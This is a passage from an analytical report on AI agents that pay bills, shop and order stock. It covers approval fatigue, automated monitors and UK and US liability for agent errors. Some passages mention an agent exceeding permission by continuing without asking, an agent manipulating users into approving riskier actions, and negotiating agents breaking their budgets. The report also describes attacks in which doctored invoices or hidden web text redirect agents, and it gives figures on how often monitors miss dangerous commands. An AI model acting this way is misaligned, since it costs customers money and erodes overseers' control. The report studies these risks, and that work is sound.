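Two other services need the customer's consent only once instead of for every payment. GoCardless (2026) has built a chat in which an agent helps people set up a monthly donation to the charity Trussell. The donor chooses £5, £10 or £15 and then enters her bank details. In a pilot by Lloyds, the pizza chain Papa John's and the payments company TrueLayer, an agent takes the customer's order and pays from her bank account. She sets spending limits in advance, under a payment mandate like those described earlier, and the bank rejects anything above them (The Paypers, *Papa John's,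 TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*).

| Service | What the customer confirms | What limits the loss from one mistaken yes |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Each purchase | The price of the basket |
| Starling's voice payments | Each payment | The amount on the screen |
| GoCardless donations | A monthly amount, once | How soon she cancels |
| Lloyds pilot | Spending limits, once | The limits she chose |

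Somebody who agrees to a £15 monthly donation and forgets about it will have paid £900 after five years. In the Lloyds pilot, as with the weekly grocery limit described earlier, a faulty agent could waste the full amount every period until the customer noticed.

Muse has the opposite weakness. It asks for approval every time, but Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) notes that a card number handed to an agent has no spending ceiling of its own. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that creates a separate digital card for agents. This protects the customer's real card details, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention a spending cap on the digital card. If Muse fills a basket with the wrong laptop and the customer approves it without looking, that is enough for the purchase to go through. A bank-enforced ceiling and a request for approval on unusual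 purchases would work better together than either does alone.

Meta did not test Muse with the FCA before the launch. Colin Payne, the regulator's head of innovation, said Meta had declined a suggestion to try it in the FCA's sandbox, where companies test products under supervision. He said such tests usually take weeks or months to plan, and Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before, so there may not have been enough time. Meta said it had engaged constructively with regulators. A test could have measured how often Muse chooses the wrong product or shows the wrong total, which a promise to ask for approval doesn't show.

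A group of banks that includes NatWest, Bank of America and ING has warned that shopping agents may ask for customers' card details and type them directly into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* reports that the group wants companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. Banks would benefit if customers kept paying through them, but their point about payment methods is sound, because the chance of getting money back can differ greatly between two purchases at the same price.

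### Lost payments and missed bills

An instant bank transfer usually arrives within seconds. The customer's bank can't simply reverse it, because the money is now in somebody else's account. The bank often has to ask another bank for help, and by then a fraudster may have withdrawn the money or moved it through several more accounts. A card payment to an established shop is easier to recover, because the shop is still in business and wants to keep accepting cards. The customer's right to a refund is a separate matter.

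Asking the customer to approve a payment first is a weak defence if somebody has deceived her. In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick people into approving the payments themselves. UK losses from this fraud rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to figures from the industry body UK Finance cited in The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent*.

Starling uses an agent to question the customer instead. If she says she is about to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the agent asks how they met, how long they have been together and why the partner can't pay. If the answers resemble a known fraud, it recommends speaking to the bank's support team. An earlier tool for spotting fake marketplace listings quadrupled the rate at which customers cancelled suspicious payments, but that figure doesn't show how many of the cancelled payments were scams. Customers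 must also opt in, and the agent can ask about a payment only if the customer mentions it.

Text that an agent reads, such as an invoice or a web page, can redirect its actions. Starling plans to let small businesses upload a picture of a bill and tell the assistant to pay it. If a criminal has changed the account number on a builder's bill, the assistant could copy the false number perfectly. The owner would see the right name and amount, and would probably approve the payment. Ordinary code could compare the account number with the one she used last time and hold the payment if it had changed. For a new builder there is no earlier number, so she would have to check the account number by phoning him, using a phone number that didn't come from the bill.

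Failing to pay can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent misses a £45 car insurance instalment and the insurer cancels the policy. If the owner then has an accident that does £4,000 of damage to her car, she has to pay for it herself. A missed rent payment might lead to a fee and a difficult conversation with the landlord, and a missed loan payment can make it harder to borrow later.

The harm from not paying also affects what an agent should do when the customer doesn't answer. An agent that is switching a customer's car insurance might cancel the old policy, prepare the new one and wait for her approval. If the request arrives while she is on a flight, she could land without any cover. The agent should buy the new policy before cancelling the old one, so that she stays insured if she doesn't answer. For regular bills of about the usual amount, it is safer to let the bank pay automatically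 and ask the customer only when the amount changes. A direct debit already does this, so an agent adds little.

### Agents that shop and bargain

The agent asks for approval at the end of a purchase, after it has decided which offers the customer will see. Microsoft researchers studied this selection stage in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a tradesperson, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared their offers and paid with simulated money.

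The best models came close to the ideal result when the search produced a good shortlist, but they did worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

An approver would find this hard to notice. Suppose the first plumber to reply asks £180 and a better one asks £140 a minute later. The customer receives a request to pay £180, which is within her £200 limit and does not include the other offer. Software outside the model could make the agent wait for five offers, or for ten minutes, and then show her the cheapest three. If most agents did this, businesses would have less reason to compete on speed.

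In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents negotiate the prices of real consumer products, including electronics and cars. One agent bought for a customer with a budget, while the other sold for a merchant and knew the wholesale price. The price depended on which models were negotiating, so a customer could do worse because the merchant had a better agent. Some buying agents agreed to prices above their budgets, and some paid more than the retail price when the budget was large enough.

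An enforced limit deals with only the first of these mistakes. If a customer has £250 to spend on headphones that any shop sells for £200, the bank can reject a deal at £260 but will pay £240. She loses £40 even though the agent stayed within the limit. The agent's budget should be no higher than the price she could get without haggling. Ordinary code can look up that price for a standard product, but not for a used car or a kitchen.

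Newer models may be better at keeping to a budget, but merchants can use newer models too. The gap between what different customers pay could also grow. Muse is free for most uses, but Meta said Muse Wonder would go first to paying subscribers. If the stronger model also bargains better, people who can't afford the subscription will tend to pay more for the same things.

### Borrowing and investing

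Some financial mistakes keep costing money after someone notices them. Suppose a customer asks her agent to deal with a £5,000 repair bill, and the agent takes out a five-year loan at 1% a month when she meant it to use her savings. She owes about £111 a month, and the interest comes to about £1,670 unless she can repay early. The loan also counts against her if she applies for a mortgage before it is repaid.

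A mistaken trade is hard to reverse at the original price. If an agent sells a £20,000 fund by mistake and the price rises by 4% before the owner notices, buying the same holding back costs £20,800. If the price had fallen instead, the owner would have gained by luck. The average result across many customers might therefore look harmless even though some had lost a great deal.

In both cases a person should approve the action first, preferably with time to think. A day's delay rarely matters for a loan or a long-term investment. Agents can still do much of the work, such as comparing rates and filling in forms.

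Professional traders can't always wait a day, and they delegated decisions to software long before language models existed. In a speech in November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggested that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation". He added that delegation is old, and so is the risk that those given power won't do what the person delegating it wants.

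### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software responsible used no AI, but it placed orders without human approval. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. On that server, the change activated an old function Knight no longer used. The function split customers' orders into smaller ones, but it no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept placing more.

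Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders but made more than 4 million trades, involving about 397 million shares. The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have been useless, and only a limit on the running total could have stopped them.

Knight had people who could have intervened. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the trading, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers. Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so five minutes spent on a wrong diagnosis cost about $50 million.

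The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in 2013. It found that the firm's main risk-monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to use automatic controls to reject orders above preset credit or capital limits. These controls have to work before an order reaches the market, because afterwards the firm owns the shares and can only sell them at whatever price it can get.

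A cap on a household's total spending works the same way. Suppose the bank sets it at £300 a day, and the agent gets stuck and pays the same £20 invoice every second. The bank would reject the sixteenth payment, probably before the customer had read the first notification. The cap would also block a genuine insurance premium of £600, so the agent would need the customer's approval to pay it. It should ask at least a week before the old policy runs out.

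## Do people catch the errors they are asked to approve?

A request to approve a £600 insurance premium protects a household only if somebody checks the request. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. This tendency is hardest to resist when the machine is usually right, and most approval requests will be correct.

Suppose a manager clears 20 requests from an ordering agent every working day, and one request in 200 is wrong. On average, she meets a wrong one every ten working days, or 23 in a year of 230 working days. If she approved every request unread, she would be right 99.5% of the time. She also gets little feedback, because an error she misses may surface weeks later or look like the supplier's mistake. At the same error rate, a household that makes 30 payments a month would meet a wrong one about every seven months.

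*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on approval in software, describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of the late 1940s, in which people watching for rare signals got much worse at it within half an hour. Such fatigue matters more to the manager than to a householder who gets one request a day. The householder's situation is closer to a 1999 flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, which the essay also describes. People whose automated aid sometimes failed to raise an alert missed 41% of the problems, while people with no aid missed 3%.

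Grid control rooms have a similar problem. Reliable automation tends to improve routine work there, but as Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, it also leaves operators with less practice at taking over when it fails. Someone supervising a virtual power plant might see hundreds of uneventful evenings and then have a few minutes to notice that a command to 100,000 thermostats is wrong. That operator at least has training and separate readings from the grid, while most householders have only an app.

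### After fifty requests

Some of the best evidence on approving an agent's actions comes from software development. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

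The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop might reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Even at a refusal rate of 13.6%, the manager would catch only about three of the 23 errors she is asked to approve each year. At half a minute per request, she would spend 38 hours a year on reviews, or about 12 hours for each error caught.

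The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone paying a bill. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a payment to the wrong account can look exactly like a payment to the right one.

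In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that developers approve them without reading. Their settings are better evidence of how much goes unchecked. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let broad classes of commands through without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. If an agent asks too often, users may therefore turn off approval altogether.

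An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the difference may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves rather than from growing trust.

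Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. In effect, they had moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent work. People who no longer refuse actions beforehand have more reason to interrupt, though, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Watching also suits programming better than payments, because a developer can often restore an earlier version of a file.

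Agents seem to comply when people reject an action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three recent models on 100 simulated retail tasks each. A person rejected the proposed action in every task, and no model went ahead with it. With only 100 tasks per model, the true rate of ignoring a rejection could still be as high as 3.7%. The result also covers only cases where a request reached a person, and GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly sometimes continued without asking.

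### Planners who change too much

People who manage stock often have the opposite problem. At many companies, software forecasts demand and planners can then change the forecast. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies with what customers bought. At three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners were also much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it.

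*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains how the changes went wrong at the same four companies. On average, planners altered 75% of the forecasts, often only slightly. Excluding the retailer, more than a third of their upward changes were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts 600 sales, a planner raises this to 650 and customers buy only 580, the error grows from 20 to 70.

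Overall, the changes at the three other companies cut the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. If the planners had been able to lower forecasts but not raise them, the improvement would have exceeded 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame the harmful increases on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They think large changes improve forecasts more than small ones because planners need courage to make them and usually have a good reason.

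The retailer's upward changes to forecasts raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover an unusually busy week, not how much the shops would probably sell. An approver can make a similar mistake if an agent's request gives a quantity but not its purpose.

Planners also sometimes approve forecasts with little scrutiny. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then tire and accept the later ones. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the same person can interfere too much early in a meeting and too little later.

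A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn a shop more money, so two field experiments measured profit directly. The first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little history to learn from and the merchants knew something about the market.

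The second experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecast that went into a stock algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher than under full automation. This may be because the merchants gave the algorithm better information before it decided, instead of overruling its decision afterwards. That fits the earlier case for checking a car owner's deadline before the optimiser starts. But the two experiments involved different tools and decisions, so comparing them can't settle whether the timing explains the difference.

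About 97% of the gain in the second experiment came from the most profitable fifth of the products, according to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix. The merchants' changes reduced profit in three of the less profitable tenths. The changes cut the average squared forecast error by about 60% for growing products but made almost no difference for established ones.

The appendix also explains how somebody with useful knowledge can still make a forecast worse. If a reviewer's changes don't shift forecasts up or down on average, they alter the forecast's random error by

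variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the changes with the software's errors

The first term is always positive, because inconsistent changes add noise. The second is negative if the reviewer tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. At the spare-parts chain, the first term was about 2,361 and the second about −4,130, so the reviews reduced the variance by roughly 1,770. If the merchants had changed the forecasts just as much, but their changes had matched the software's errors half as closely, the second term would have been about −2,065 and the reviews would have increased the variance.

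Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for just over half of products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) similarly found that store managers delayed orders an algorithm recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none.

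These findings weaken the argument that approvers know things an agent doesn't, at least for routine stock, but they don't refute it for unusual orders. An approver who can only say yes or no can't make the small adjustments that often reduced accuracy, or raise an order out of optimism. Refusing an order is more like making a large downward adjustment, which typically helped.

### Watching an agent shop

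Checking a shopping agent's work is different because the evidence is spread over many web pages. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in a shopping basket, and one of the nine completed attempts went wrong. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged all three items as added, and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. A display that took its list from the shop's basket would have shown the mistake.

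A harder task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with the wrong answer, even though the participants could watch the browser, read every step and intervene.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Another 12 people found errors faster with it but were barely more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The groups were too small to reveal modest improvements, but the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a display by whether users like it.

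Some web pages are also designed to mislead. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents on pages with tricks such as false claims of scarcity. It records 17 cases in which a supervisor missed the trick because of the agent's pace or the limits of the screen, and nine in which the supervisor disagreed with the agent's choice and wanted to correct it. People who browsed without an agent also missed some tricks, often because they skimmed the page. Supervision can therefore help, but the agent's speed leaves supervisors less time than they need.

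### Which designs help

One option is for agents to ask for approval less often, and about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users evidently give plans more thought, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found an error in it. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a study by He and colleagues found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

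The stock experiments support asking for approval selectively. If the manager reviewed only the most valuable fifth of her orders, she would have four requests a day instead of 20 and could spend five times as long on each. Enforced limits would have to cover the other 16. Rare requests to approve large, irreversible payments are worthwhile even if the approver misses most errors. In the earlier cost test, reviewing an irrevocable £5,000 payment cost 50p, and a reviewer who caught only 5% of errors would still prevent an average loss of £1.25 per payment.

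Designers can also change what the request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a request that shows only the last step doesn't reveal that the file contains the full invoices.

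Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
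| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The consequence screen for the invoices showed that the attachment came from the full invoices and would go to the auditor, but not whether this was allowed. The screen may have prevented some unsafe approvals compared with the full log, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favour, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people more information, which also took them about twice as long to judge.

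Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests were unsafe, which gave people an unusual reason to stay alert. The study doesn't show how they would do after 199 correct requests in a row. Still, stating consequences is easy and suits household money well. "After this payment you will have £90, and your £750 rent is due on Friday" is more useful than a list of the agent's steps.

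Another approach is to let the agent act, then have people review the result and undo it if they want. None of these experiments measured how much loss an undo button prevents, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' later participants reviewed finished tasks and still missed errors. Reviewing afterwards should work better when people can feel or see the result, as with a cold living room, than when they can't, as with a poor interest rate. Many of the Colorado customers who knew about a thermostat event opted out, while most of the employees in the pension study stayed at a low savings rate that nothing in daily life drew to their attention.

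A second, independent check has the best results so far. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The check uses a separate model to judge each action, so it isn't deterministic and can make mistakes. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of an earlier version, in which the check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked about 20% of the legitimate ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

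It might seem safest to use the automated check and a person together. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what the person would add:

- both stopped 137 commands;
- only the automated check stopped 800;
- only the person stopped 6;
- neither stopped 110.

People and the check together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so the cases that were hard for the check were apparently hard for people too. People might do better if they saw only the few actions that the check flagged as doubtful, but this experiment didn't test that.

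Hossain and colleagues instead tested a monitor that records where each file came from and compares the result of an action with the user's instructions. When the monitor could block actions, the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with little harm to legitimate work. Ordinary code can similarly check payments, for example by detecting that a builder's account number has changed. But this kind of check needs a written instruction to compare the action with, and a household may not have written one.

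Planted errors, suggested earlier for testing approvers, could also give them practice. If one request in 20 were a test, the manager would see a wrong request about once a day instead of once every ten days, and she would get immediate feedback. The tests might keep her alert, but she might only learn to recognise them, so the planted errors would need to resemble real ones.

### What approval does besides catching errors

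People who favour approval can reply that it is meant to give the person a say and make somebody responsible, as well as to catch errors. A customer who wants to choose her own insurer has a reason to be asked even if the agent would choose just as well.

The evidence gives some support to the argument from consent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed while the agent worked. Someone may ask for the cheapest hotel, then change her mind when she learns it is beside a motorway. The agent hasn't made an error, and a better model wouldn't remove the need to ask. The researchers therefore expect user review to remain important. If people use plans to express what they want, that would also help explain the high rejection rate for plans.

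But this argument supports asking people about choices they care about, while they can still change the plan. It gives little support for asking permission to run the dishwasher at 02:15, or for making the fiftieth request of the afternoon. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an agent with its own goals could exploit inattentive users by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions. The record of consent would then make the agent's behaviour look more legitimate than it was.

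The argument from responsibility is weaker when approvers catch so few errors. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and argued that such oversight can create compliance on paper and shift blame to the person who clicked "confirm". If about 95 people in 100 would approve a dangerous command after fifty requests, it makes little sense to call one of them careless. The company that chose to send fifty requests had more control over the result than the approver did. Before holding approvers responsible, it should plant errors to test how many they can realistically catch.

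## Who is answerable in law, and who bears the loss?

An approver who misses an error may have to pay for it. Once a customer has authorised a payment, her bank generally owes her no automatic refund, even if she approved it without reading the details. Asking customers for approval may therefore protect a company more than it protects them.

One error from each domain will help show who pays. A household's agent sends £2,000 meant for a builder to a stranger's account. A shop's agent orders 500 cases of a product when the shop needs 50. A heating agent leaves a heat pump off during a freeze, and the pipes burst.

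Businesses that use AI agents must still meet their legal duties. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that four British regulators have said organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. The regulators cover competition, finance, data protection and communications, and work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). But a duty to follow the rules doesn't determine who repays a particular loss.

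### A payment to the wrong person

In the UK, the answer depends mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment and whether a criminal was involved.

| How the £2,000 went astray | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the customer's stolen login | Her bank, except for up to £35 |
| A criminal tricked her into approving the payment | Her bank and the recipient's bank, half each, except for up to £100 |
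| The agent misread the account number and she approved it | The customer, unless the recipient returns the money |
| The agent paid the wrong account under a standing permission | Unclear |
| Hidden text on a web page deceived the agent, and she approved nothing | Unclear |

The first row follows from the Payment Services Regulations 2017. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose this protection. A separate scheme covers people whom criminals trick into paying, up to £85,000, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes. In the third row, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to get the money back.

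Suppose the customer had told her agent to spend up to £3,000 a month on repairs. She could argue that she agreed to pay her builder, not a stranger. The bank could reply that she agreed to any payment within the limit. Mills concludes that existing payment frameworks assume human approval and don't fit payments an agent makes under delegated authority.

Payment firms have found ways around that assumption. UK rules usually require a customer to prove her identity in two ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes two arrangements. In one, she does this once, when she sets up the agent. In the other, she lists trusted shops that need no further authentication. In both, the agent later chooses what to buy and starts the payment. Whether this is enough will depend on what she consented to as well as how she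 consented. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on this.

A signed mandate like the one described earlier would settle many of these disputes. If it names the builder's account, a payment to any other account is clearly outside it. The bank would also need to know which agent it was dealing with. The UK has no legal definition of an agent's identity, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes Mills's concern that the market may produce several incompatible standards.

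The last row is a difficult case because the fraud scheme covers criminals who deceive the customer, and here the criminal manipulated her software. She might do better by arguing that the payment was unauthorised, since refunds for unauthorised payments have no £85,000 limit. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that if regulators extended the fraud scheme's approach to agents, payment companies' losses could add up to a large sum, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. It suggests that payment companies agree in advance to share the risk with the agents' developers.

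In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary gives the example of a family member who takes more than the customer allowed, in which case she bears the whole loss.

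If a court treated an agent like that family member, a customer who shared her password would pay for everything the agent did until she told the bank it was no longer authorised. The comparison isn't exact, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court might instead look at the company that runs the agent, or treat the agent as the customer's own tool, but she would probably lose either way. She has a better argument if a criminal was involved, because transfers by someone who obtained her login through fraud are unauthorised, and her share of the loss can be as low as $50 if she reports it promptly. It is unsettled whether deceiving her agent counts as obtaining her login through fraud.

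American officials haven't said who is liable when an AI agent makes a transfer it shouldn't have. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to tell a Senate committee who should pay. Some banks already hold customers liable if they let an agent into their accounts. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, says agents shouldn't have access to accounts yet because they can't resist hidden instructions well enough. Its members would gain from keeping rival services out, but they would also be the first to hear from customers who lost money.

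A wrong purchase is often easier to reverse than a payment to the wrong person. UK consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so a customer whose agent chose the wrong laptop can usually send it back. This right doesn't cover fresh food or tickets for a dated event, so a household that lets an agent buy these needs a lower spending limit for them.

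### What British regulators have decided so far

Demand may grow faster than the rules. Mills found that one in five UK adults is open to AI making financial decisions for them. Interest is strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments, where a mistake can take years to show. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. But customers who follow bad advice from such a tool generally can't use the formal complaint routes that apply to regulated advisers. Only 40% of consumers realise this, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

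The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in late November as guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A bank and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules even if another company supplies the agent. They must understand how much autonomy the agent has and be able to control it in real time. Possible penalties include fines, prosecution and bans on individuals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

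The Paypers reports that an agent's provider may need the FCA's authorisation if the agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice. This depends on what the agent does, not on what the provider calls itself. A spending assistant's provider could therefore need authorisation after an update that lets the assistant apply for loans.

On 30 October the four regulators also issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin, it asks businesses to work out how customers give an agent permission, who is responsible when something goes wrong and how customers can put it right. It also asks them to consider how to disclose any commercial interest that affects the agent's recommendations. In a November letter to ministers, published by DRCF (2026), the regulators said they want companies to approach them early,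 meet the rules before launch and check again whenever the product changes.

This pressure has had some effect. Legal 500 reports that Meta changed its consumer terms for Muse after talks with the competition regulator, and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the data protection regulator. But none of this guarantees the customer her £2,000. The FCA has asked banks to consider the liabilities they would take on by accepting an agent's instructions. It has also told consumers to make sure they understand what protections, "if any", they have, as CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports, but few could work that out from an app's terms.

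The FCA said in March that it would consider whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). In October its chief executive told MPs that it wasn't yet seeking new powers. The FCA plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, and a rule on mistaken payments would belong there.

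### Ten times the stock

Suppose the unwanted 450 cases cost £20 each, or £9,000 in total. In most American states, the shop could not avoid paying by arguing that no person agreed to buy them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two companies' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects such contracts, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the company.

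The American rules do help some people who make mistakes. A buyer who types 500 instead of 50 on a supplier's website can cancel if the site gave her no chance to correct the error, she acts promptly and she hasn't used the goods. But this protection covers only an individual's error in dealing with another party's software. If the buyer's own software made the error, the buyer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

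The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, dealt with this problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under this one, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. If the parties haven't agreed how to attribute an automated action, it counts as the act of whoever uses the system for that purpose. The order therefore counts as the shop's, even though the shop didn't expect it.

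The model law then makes an exception for unexpected actions. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, the supplier can't rely on the order if both of these are true:

- the shop could not reasonably have expected its agent to act this way;
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it.

A shop that has bought 50 cases every week for three years has a fair argument on the second condition, because an order for 500 looks like a mistake. The argument is weaker in the week before Christmas. The first condition may be harder to meet. Research has shown that ordering agents can behave very differently in repeated runs, so a supplier could argue that the shop should have expected an occasional wildly unusual order. As this problem becomes better known, careless buyers will be less able to rely on the exception.

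It is also hard to say what the supplier knew if its own software accepted the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's software sold currency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court held that Quoine had no right to do so. To decide whether the trading firm knew of a mistake, the judges looked mainly at what its programmer had in mind when he wrote the software. By that test, the programmer of a supplier's ordering system almost certainly knew nothing about one shop's 500 cases.

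The shop should phone the supplier before the lorry leaves. If the shop refuses the goods and the supplier can sell them to someone else at the same price, the supplier has lost little, and a court would normally base damages on that loss. There is less room to negotiate over fresh food. The two companies could also agree beforehand that any order above three times the recent average needs confirmation, which would settle what each of them expected.

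The shop is unlikely to recover its £9,000 from the company that supplied the model. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Unlike a corner shop, a large retailer may be able to negotiate better terms. The article also describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two American senators announced in October. It could make the builders and users of agents liable when an agent hacks something, but the shop's loss came from surplus stock.

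Companies are also answerable for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website's chatbot, which had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal's decisions bind only the parties, but American regulators are taking a similar position. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that liability under US consumer protection law extends to what a company's autonomous agents do.

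### A heat pump left off in a freeze

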